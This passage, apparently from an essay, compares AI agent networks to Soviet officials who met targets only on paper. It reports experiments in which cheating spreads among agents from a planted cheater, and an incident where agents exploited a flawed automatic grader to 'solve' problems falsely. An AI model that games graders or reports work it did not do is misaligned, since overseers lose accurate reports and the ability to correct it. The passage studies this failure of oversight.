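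Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that persistently cheated in each network. Over four rounds, the share of agents cheating grew from 11 to 30 per cent, but it reached only 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted an act of cheating. In a smaller experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed that the cheating had been accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it showed no verdict.

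This looks much like the spread of unpunished dealing in the Komsomol, but Solnick's officials feared that their organisation would collapse. Vaid's agents had nothing to keep, nowhere to go and no reason to wonder whether their employer would survive, so q and V in the inequality played no part. They may have taken acceptance as a sign that the rule didn't really apply, or they may simply have learned from the record that the method worked. They resembled the Komsomol committees that enrolled schoolchildren to raise the membership count more than the officials who left with the bank balance.

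The habit was also fairly shallow. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A regime's choice of model could therefore matter as much as its system of supervision.

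Google DeepMind saw AI agents start cheating without anyone planting the cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 shared problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, like the stove manufacturer in the steel example. About 24 per cent acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the false solutions, warned other agents and filed complaints, but had no means of stopping the cheating.

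AI whistleblowers may be rarer outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour spreading through a swarm of agents, with no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. The agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

A ruler served by such agents could receive excellent reports while the state worked badly. He would face the Soviet problem of officials who met their targets only on paper, and he might have no human subordinates left who could tell him about it. Vaid's experiments could not show whether agents would go further and obey a rival, because they included no rival.
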